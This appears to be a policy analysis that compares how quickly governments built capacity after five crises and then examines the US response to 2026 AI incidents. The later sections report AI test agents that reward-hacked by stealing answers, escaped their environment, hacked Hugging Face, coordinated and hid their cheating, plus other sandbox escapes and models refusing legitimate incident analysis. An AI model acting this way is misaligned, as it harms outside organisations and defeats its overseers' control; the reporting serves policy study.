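TSA's weaknesses came to light because people outside the agency kept trying to get past its checkpoints. A government could similarly test an AI evaluation body by having independent researchers train a model to hide a dangerous ability, mix it in with ordinary models, and see whether the evaluators found it. The tests would also need regular review. GAO (2019) reports that TSA discovered in 2015 that its own covert testing was deficient. If Congress funded the tests in the law that created the body, it could learn within a year or two whether the new staff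 were competent.

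## Other crises and how fast governments built after them

TSA had hired its screeners within 16 months of the September 11 attacks, but 16 years after the attacks they were still missing most mock weapons. Some bodies founded after other crises became competent far sooner, and others took more than a decade just to open. The table counts the months from each of five crises to a law or order, funding, a working body, and a first result that shows competence. The last column, which takes some judgement, gives the body's first success at its main job that outsiders could check. That success doesn't prove the body was reliable from then on.

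| Crisis and starting date | Response | Law or order | Money | Working body | First result that shows competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | ARPA | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 (communications satellite) |
| Sputnik | NASA | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 (weather satellite) |
| COVID-19, 10 January 2020 | Operation Warp Speed | 4 | Under 3 | 4 | 11 (authorised vaccine) |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Under 1 | Existing budget | Existed already | No clear date |
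| Three Mile Island | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 8 (industry charter) | 8 (company fees) | Within 21 | About 106 (change of management at a bad plant) |
| Chemical accidents, from Bhopal, 3 December 1984 | Chemical Safety Board | 71 | 155 | 157 | 166 (accident report) |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Emergency pipeline directives | Under 1 | Existing budget | Existed already | None by month 29, when an audit found gaps |
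| Colonial Pipeline | Incident-reporting law | 10 | 10 | No final rule by month 66 | None |

### Sputnik

The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, without a new agency. The army's rocket team, led by Wernher von Braun, used a launcher it had first flown in 1956. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California supplied the satellite.

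A week later the defence secretary created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage military research on space and missile defence. ARPA could start quickly because it didn't need to build laboratories. It hired its director from General Electric and got most of its scientists through a contract with a non-profit institute, which could pay more than the civil service. The armed forces and their suppliers did the engineering. In December 1958 an ARPA project launched a small communications satellite that broadcast a recorded Christmas message from President Eisenhower from orbit.

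By then ARPA had lost much of its work. Eisenhower wanted civilians to run space exploration, and on 29 July 1958 he signed the law that created NASA. The new agency opened on 1 October with about 8,000 employees, nearly all of them from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research agency founded in 1915. They brought three large laboratories. NASA later absorbed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and von Braun's team.

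Congress also let NASA hire up to 260 scientists, engineers and managers outside the civil service system and sign "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most federal purchasing rules.

Even with these advantages, NASA did not succeed at once. Its first three moon probes fell back to Earth. In April 1960 it launched the first successful weather satellite, a project it inherited from ARPA. Alan Shepard became the first American in space in May 1961, three weeks after the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit.

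The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, isn't in the table because it paid for students and teaching instead of creating an agency. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had long wanted federal money for education, and Sputnik allowed them to present it as a defence measure, which fits Kingdon's account very well. Training new experts is probably the most reliable way to relieve a shortage of them, but it is also among the slowest. The Act's first graduate fellows started in autumn 1959, and few could have finished a doctorate before 1962.

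### Operation Warp Speed

Congress had already approved the money when the White House announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. *Operation Warp Speed expands governmental effort on vaccine, therapeutic and diagnostic countermeasures*, published in Pharmaceutical Commerce, reported that the announcement included no new funding. The programme had nearly $10 billion available, mainly from the CARES Act of 27 March, together with existing health budgets.

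Operation Warp Speed also needed few new institutions. The government's *Fact Sheet Operation Warp Speed* describes a partnership between parts of the health department and the Defense Department. The partnership included the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which Congress had created in 2006 to pay for this kind of product. The program added a small leadership team, under a former drug company executive and an army general, that could coordinate these agencies and spend quickly.

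The programme saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that vaccine development followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as running clinical trial phases alongside each other and alongside animal studies. Between July and November 2020 the government signed production contracts for six vaccine candidates, so companies could manufacture doses before they knew whether their vaccine worked. If it failed, the government would bear much of the loss. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after China released the virus's genome, and a second a week later.

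How much Warp Speed contributed to this is open to dispute. Mother Jones' *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) reports that Moderna began developing its vaccine on 14 January and BioNTech on 26 January, and that more than two dozen companies were at work by the middle of February. BioNTech and its partner Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for development, but they received an advance order worth almost $2 billion. The best case for the programme is that, although it didn't cause the vaccines to exist, it made doses available in bulk much sooner than the companies would have managed on their own.

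Some of the government's investments failed. The Department of Defense's *Coronavirus* (2021), an official timeline, records a December 2020 agreement with Merck to develop and manufacture a COVID treatment, which Merck abandoned the following April. AstraZeneca's vaccine never received US authorisation. These failures mattered little because the country needed only one or two good vaccines. Vaccinating people went worse at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then.

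### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had regulated reactors since 1975, so it could respond to the accident at once. Within a week it was instructing operators to check for the same faults. In the following weeks it ordered changes at the manufacturer's other reactors, most of which shut down while their operators made the changes. It issued no new full-power licences until August 1980, when it also published stricter rules on emergency planning.

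Reforming the commission was harder. A presidential inquiry reported within seven months and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

Meanwhile, the electricity companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each company's plants and compare them with the best in the industry. It was inspecting plants in 1980. As a private body, INPO could hire without following civil service rules, and many of its early staff were former nuclear navy officers or people on loan from the companies.

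The companies had a strong motive to pay for inspectors. Another accident at anyone's plant could have turned the public against all of them, and they expected the government to impose something stricter if they did nothing. Sharing information also carried little commercial risk, because most were local monopolies and did not compete for customers.

INPO learned to assess plants years before it could force them to improve. For years its inspectors criticised Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president took the matter to the owner's board in January 1988, and the company's top executives soon left. The table lists this as INPO's first clear success, which is a harsh standard because its inspections were probably useful much earlier. Unplanned automatic shutdowns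 at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC was pressing the same plants at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

An INPO for AI might be worth having, but it would build capacity in the industry rather than in government. AI companies also compete fiercely, and an inspector on loan from one of them would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

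### The Chemical Safety Board

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Eight months later, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded fairly quickly with a 1986 law that made companies tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held.

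Setting up a body to investigate chemical accidents took far longer. After an explosion killed 23 workers at a Phillips plant in Texas in October 1989, Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. The board would find the causes of accidents and make recommendations, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes, but it could not issue rules.

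The board did not open for another seven years. The Bush administration did not set it up, and in 1995 the Clinton administration proposed to save money by leaving the work to existing regulators. Congress voted $4 million for the board in the autumn of 1997, and it opened in January 1998. That same month an explosion killed four workers at an explosives plant in Nevada, and the board published its report on the causes in September.

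The board produced a useful investigation within nine months of opening, though disputes among its members and a backlog of unfinished cases followed. Almost all of the 166 months in the table were political delay. Anyone who judged progress by laws passed would have recorded a success in 1990. This is the most discouraging of the five cases for anyone expecting a warning shot to produce an AI investigation board, because this board was small, cheap and already authorized by law, and it still had to wait for funding.

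### Colonial Pipeline

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 stopped fuel deliveries along much of the East Coast for about a week. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), TSA issued its first mandatory directive on 26 May, 19 days after the attack. Operators had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and assess their weaknesses. A second directive, on 19 July, required specific protections and a recovery plan. TSA could move this fast because the law that created it allows emergency directives without public comment.

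TSA also had more pipeline security staff than it had two years earlier. The number had varied between one and 14 since 2010, and stood at five in early 2019, according to FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019). In July 2021, TSA's head, David Pekoske, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of David P. Pekoske* (2021) that the agency had expanded the staff from six to 39 since a 2018 law. The 39 included ten cybersecurity specialists who had not yet arrived. TSA had set up a 20-member team to assess pipelines in fiscal year 2020, before the attack. The crisis may have brought in some of the specialists, but much of the growth came from an ordinary statute and earlier criticism by auditors.

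Pekoske also reported that every designated operator had complied with the first directive. But appointing a coordinator and filling in a self-assessment are fairly easy. A DHS Office of Inspector General audit (2023) found that TSA had not made sure operators met the directives' requirements on time. As HSToday reported, several critical operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the second directive. TSA had no formal system for tracking what they had not met.

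In January 2024, more than two and a half years after the attack, GAO reported that TSA's directives did not match leading practice against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. GAO recommended that the department find out how widely transport companies had adopted such practices. GAO's *Surface Transportation* (2024), published that November, reported that the department had still not done so.

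The directives were also meant to be temporary. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule covering about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, but it had not finished the rule by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In the meantime, TSA kept renewing and revising its emergency orders, and issued more than twenty for pipelines and railways.

Congress passed a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and water to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from the AI testing centre CAISI) issues a final rule.

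The law itself allowed for much of the delay. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. It published the proposal slightly late, in April 2024, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. Companies had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. A lapse in the department's funding delayed meetings with them in spring 2026, and in July Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported another target date, this time in September.

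CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Five and a half years after the pipeline shut down, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else could report voluntarily, using a form that CISA had improved on 9 November.

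### What the fast cases shared

An existing organisation helps if it already does nearly the same work. NASA's staff had been studying flight for decades, and Warp Speed used officials who already bought medical products. CISA also existed already, but it had to start demanding reports from an estimated 316,000 organisations. The Coast Guard had an easier job after the Colonial Pipeline attack because it added cybersecurity duties to security plans that ports and ships already had to submit. It published its final rule in January 2025, about 44 months after the attack. Inheriting an organisation can also be a burden. The Department of Homeland Security had 22 existing agencies and needed more than a decade to combine them.

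ARPA and INPO were new organizations that started quickly with staff who had learned the work elsewhere. They are probably the more useful comparison for AI. A new testing body could start within months if it could borrow enough people who already test frontier models, but most of them work for the companies it would test.

Mature technology was probably necessary for the vaccines and satellites to arrive so soon. By 2020 scientists had worked on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades and had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. But immature technology can't explain the slow cases. Accident investigation was an established craft long before 1990, and CISA could already receive reports through a website. AI evaluation is less mature than accident investigation or online reporting, since no accepted test can establish that a frontier model is safe. If an incident exposed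 a danger nobody knew how to test for, more money would fund research, but the results might take years.

A measurable goal helps mainly when missing it has consequences. Everyone could see whether a satellite was in orbit or a vaccine had prevented disease in a trial. TSA's hiring deadlines were equally visible, and it met them at great expense. CISA also had a clear goal, a final rule by October 2025, but few voters were waiting for it and many companies were happy for it to be late.

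Another weakness of numerical goals is that an agency can meet them without doing the job well, as TSA did. If a law required a government body to test every frontier model before release, the body could comply by running the same easy tests on each one.

Contracts with private firms distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones better than the other factors do, though this may be because they indicate whether industry supported the effort. Aerospace and drug companies stood to earn billions if the programmes succeeded, while chemical and pipeline companies faced more investigations and paperwork. INPO was an exception, as its members paid for their own inspections because they feared the alternative more. After a warning shot, AI companies would gladly sell the government computing power and defensive software, but they might resist giving its inspectors access to their models.

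All the fast cases also had flexible rules for spending and hiring. In 2020, officials bought vaccines from several companies using "other transactions", the same kind of agreement NASA had used. Such rules help a government that wants to build capacity, but they don't create that desire. In 2021, the Department of Homeland Security gained the power to hire cybersecurity experts directly. Yet its cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 and still had hundreds of critical vacancies the following September (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

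None of these five factors explains why the Chemical Safety Board waited so long. It lacked a president who wanted it, and it had no money until Congress lost patience. Eisenhower and Trump, by contrast, had strong political reasons to want a satellite and a vaccine quickly. Lasting support from political leaders may matter more than anything about an agency's design, and a warning shot can't guarantee that support after news coverage fades.

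### How much five cases can prove

These are mostly famous cases, and people remember the successes better than the failures. Hall and Packard (2022), two officials who worked on Warp Speed's successor, called Warp Speed a twenty-first century Manhattan Project in the title of their paper, *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*. Few people compare the Chemical Safety Board to the Manhattan Project. There must also be crises after which nobody founded anything, and they would not appear in a table like this one.

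How long a government's response took depends on which event the count starts from. The law creating the Chemical Safety Board took 71 months counted from Bhopal but 13 counted from the Phillips explosion, though the board didn't open until more than eight years after that explosion. The response to COVID-19 would look much slower if the count began with SARS, which had already warned governments about coronaviruses. The starting point would also be unclear for an AI incident in 2027, because governments have been discussing the danger since at least 2023 and some have already built part of what they would need.

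The possible causes of speed also occurred together. Warp Speed had money, willing companies, mature science, a clear goal and presidential backing, and comparing five crises cannot show which of these it could have done without. Each slow case does at least show that a particular advantage is not enough by itself. CISA, for example, had an existing organisation and a deadline but was still late.

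The fast cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because most of them involved getting a product made. With a product, a government can pay several suppliers and keep whatever works. Judging an industry requires staff who can tell when a company is wrong about its own technology, and keep doing so as the technology changes. Warp Speed needed such people too, but they already worked at the FDA, which had been reviewing vaccines since 1972 and could tell from the trial data whether to authorise one.

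The government did much worse in the same crisis when it had to produce a new test itself. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a virus test with a faulty component, and most of them could not test reliably until the end of the month, while the virus spread largely undetected. Building an AI testing centre is more like developing that test than ordering a vaccine. After a warning shot, a government could probably buy secure computers and defensive software within months, but it would still need people who knew what to test for and could recognise a bad test.

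## What the US government did after the AI incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 alarmed US officials about AI. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Neither event killed anyone, and both left time to respond. The government's response is therefore the most direct evidence so far on whether a warning shot leads a government to build capacity.

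### Mythos and the June order

In 2025, the Trump administration tried not to interfere with AI companies. Three days after taking office, President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. That July, the White House published a plan that treated AI as a race with China and regulation as an obstacle. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June 2026 as a turn towards caution and counts Mythos among the reasons.

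Mythos worried officials because a hostile user might find and exploit flaws with it in systems that banks and the government depend on. Anthropic and the administration tried at first to limit who could use it, but experts soon pointed out that other companies, some Chinese, had similar models or would shortly. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his fears about the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which had been on bad terms with the administration since February. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk".

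Officials were responding here to a demonstration of a model's capabilities, not to a disaster. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasting study had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments would, and the same seems to have been true of the White House.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed in private on 2 June allowed 30.

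Even the 30 days are voluntary under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and choose with officials which partners get it next. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability that several agencies had 60 days to develop. Trump also gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and repair software flaws together. Under one clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

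Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for that clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. A source also told Axios that Sacks had secured the voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. But Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had gained little by delaying the order, because Trump signed practically the same document. The only notable changes BGR found from the May draft were the shorter window and an added role for the commerce secretary.

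Parts of the order would build capacity if agencies carried them out. The classified tests need people to write and run them, and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, had 60 days to widen a recruitment route for cybersecurity specialists. But a president can't appropriate money, so all of this depended on the funds Congress made available.

On 6 June Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously, banned its use for unlawful surveillance of Americans, and let the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. Klare traces the supplier rule to the quarrel with Anthropic, so at least part of the memorandum was not a response to Mythos.

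### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards that Anthropic offered to the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one firm that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in its alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

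US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use the models. The company disabled both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, although he didn't oversee AI testing. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter to Anthropic emphasized a different risk, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

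The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026), but Fable stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them. It also strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help create a common scale for grading "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

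Lutnick's authority to do this was uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether export law lets the government dictate who may use an AI system. There was also no settled procedure. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back the initial release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which reached the public on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the arrangement an "ad hoc regulatory regime" and reported that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. Officials denied running a licensing system.

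### The breach of Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach two days after it became widely available. OpenAI was testing how well Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could hack, and had lowered their safeguards for the test. Agents running on the two models concluded that stealing the answers was the best way to get a high score. They escaped the test environment and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets.

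The scale became clearer at a Senate hearing that autumn (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated. Painter described the attack as an offshoot of their larger effort to cheat.

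On 16 July Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion and said it had reported it to the police. It did not know whose agents were responsible but suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. On 24 July OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). It had published the report by early September.

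The government had no rule that would have revealed the breach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out that the public knew about it only because both companies chose to disclose it. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), she argued that the administration's new approach focused on testing models before release and missed how companies use unreleased models internally. The breach came from an internal test, so a release check on the stronger model would have come too late.

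Anthropic then searched its records for similar events and found three less serious cases in which its models had left a test environment and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August. Liu reports that Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the Senate hearing that policymakers didn't know the full scale of such incidents, because many may never become public.

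Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack on the company with American models, but the models kept refusing because the requests looked like hacking, so they used a Chinese model instead. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, expected governments to restrict freely available models with strong hacking abilities, and thought they would then have to provide frontier AI defences themselves. That would require far more technical staff than evaluating models does.

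### Congress, the accord and the task force

Officials reacted to the breach at different speeds. The table counts the days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July to the main steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | A House subcommittee's leaders and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 13 |
| 10 September | Senator Hawley opens an investigation | 51 |
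| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 70 |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 71 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 75 |

The House members asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to brief them. The attorneys general, all Republicans, told the company to preserve its data about the breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded details of this and other cases of "AI models going rogue". The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that both senators were also responding to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week and accused AI companies of putting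 competition ahead of safety.

Hawley held his hearing in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Altman declined to appear. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, and the law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning a company would pay even if it wasn't careless. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Most of these proposals were about what companies must do. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos came closest to asking for government capacity when he said that many small utilities lacked the staff to monitor their networks and that operators needed a clearer federal contact during an attack.

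Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that restrictions might give China an advantage. Senator Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts its internet so severely, would allow rogue agents in its own economy. Tan's model would predict this dispute after a warning shot, with politicians who accept the danger still afraid of falling behind.

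The day before the hearing, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord promising four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They also said they would work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

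Nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If enough politicians agree with Sacks, the accord could make the problem seem solved and close the policy window.

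On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He had just ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Office of Personnel Management head Scott Kupor. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vance and Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

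These are powerful people, but they all already had demanding jobs, and none is known for testing AI models. The Force looks much like the White House office that Tom Ridge ran after September 11. It has better access to the president than Ridge seems to have had in practice, and Kupor could make it easier for agencies to hire engineers if Trump wanted him to.

The Force might also hand much of the work to industry. The White House had been considering a private standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar for AI, with membership that would be voluntary at first and compulsory once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable.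 Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote on 8 October that Clayton might let the companies set up such a body.

### Whether the breach was a warning shot

Peter Wallich, who used to work at UK AISI, called the breach "a clear warning shot" a day after OpenAI disclosed it. Hobbhahn told the Senate that the year's incidents were warning shots and that people might not be so lucky next time. The breach fits the definition of a warning shot, but people disagreed about which danger it revealed.

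The law professor Kate Klonick distinguished three readings of the episode in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Enthusiasts saw proof of how good AI had become. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "mind-blowing" that the agents had done it all by themselves. People who fear AI could cause human extinction were both impressed and frightened by the same ability. Many security professionals thought OpenAI had simply been careless. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

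Klonick sided mostly with the security professionals, and she thought OpenAI had described its mistake in a way that flattered its products. The company described models so capable and determined that they had fought their way out, and did not talk about negligence or a badly built test environment. In her words, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI even enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. Klonick argued that warning people a product is dangerously powerful can also help to sell it, especially when the company may soon offer shares to the public. She was not suggesting that OpenAI had staged the breach.

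Klonick worried that officials who accepted OpenAI's description would choose the wrong remedy. The day after the disclosure, two House members unveiled a bill to make companies build a way to shut down their models. A shutdown switch is useful against a machine that is too powerful. Klonick instead wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of test environments, and liability for harm to outsiders. Toner suggested testing the safety of the best models inside each company every few months. She thought regulators might eventually work permanently in AI companies' offices, as they do in large banks.

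Later evidence supports both Klonick and the people she criticised. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The state attorneys general had already cited signs of trouble inside OpenAI before July, including an agent that left later versions of itself instructions for escaping. These reports suggest ordinary negligence. But a poorly secured test environment doesn't explain why hundreds of agents worked together to cheat and then tried to hide it. If, as Toner says, the developers don't know how to prevent such behaviour, better security would reduce the damage but wouldn't remove the cause.

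Gwern had predicted such arguments. Some commentators, including Platformer in *A big week for AI denialism* in late July, complained that hardly anyone was ready to face what the breach implied. But two months later senators from both parties were discussing how to control AI agents, so the disagreement didn't make officials ignore the breach.

They had ignored quite similar events before. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article from August, lists several:

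- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
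- In April Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped a test environment and, without instructions, posted on public web pages. The information was deep inside a 244-page document.
- On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish.

The newsletter suggests that the July breach drew attention partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI said it was important. The Mexican case did far more measurable harm, but Anthropic never published a prominent, separate report on it, so the details came from less well-known security firms. The July breach also involved more advanced hacking ability than Anthropic's incidents, which may be why Congress and the attorneys general concentrated on OpenAI.

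Another likely reason is that nobody could blame a human attacker. When Chinese spies or criminals use a model, officials can treat the case as ordinary espionage or crime and respond with sanctions and arrests. In July the victim had a public platform, and the only ones to blame were the agents and the company that ran them. Hugging Face had also announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI couldn't shape the public account before its critics heard the news. These circumstances made the attack a fairly strong focusing event by Birkland's criteria, even though it hurt nobody.

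The newsletter concludes that an incident becomes a warning shot only if people choose to publicise it and explain it well. That gives AI companies a great deal of influence over which dangers governments notice. A government testing team could also publicise incidents if it heard about them.

### How much of the response the events caused

There is a good case that Mythos changed policy. An administration that had spent a year removing AI rules signed an order on AI-assisted hacking about two months after Mythos proved extremely good at hacking. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought Mythos had "really alarmed policymakers", and the heads of the NSA and the CIA had expressed grave concern.

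But the shift had begun before April. In February a campaigner for AI safeguards told the New York Times that politics had turned in his movement's favour. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave the administration a reason unrelated to hacking to want more control over AI companies, and it may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic in June. The dispute can't fully explain the controls, since the government also asked OpenAI to delay a model at around the same time.

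The July breach clearly drew attention. The letters, Hawley's investigation and the hearing all named it, and the accord's promise about unintended hacking clearly refers to events like it. Its effect on policy is harder to find. The White House was already reviewing the idea of a FINRA-style body when Bloomberg reported it in the week before OpenAI's disclosure. The accord continued the voluntary approach of the June order, and on the day the companies signed it, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The sponsors of the bill on shutting models down had probably been working on it already, since hardly anyone can draft legislation overnight. All of this fits Kingdon's description of people attaching their existing solutions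 to a new problem.

The accord came five weeks before the midterms, when opposition to data centres was a growing problem for Republicans and most people polled thought AI companies were doing too little about safety. Trump used the same meeting to defend data centres and said the companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they build. He would have had political reasons to appear with AI executives promising good behaviour even without the Hugging Face hack.

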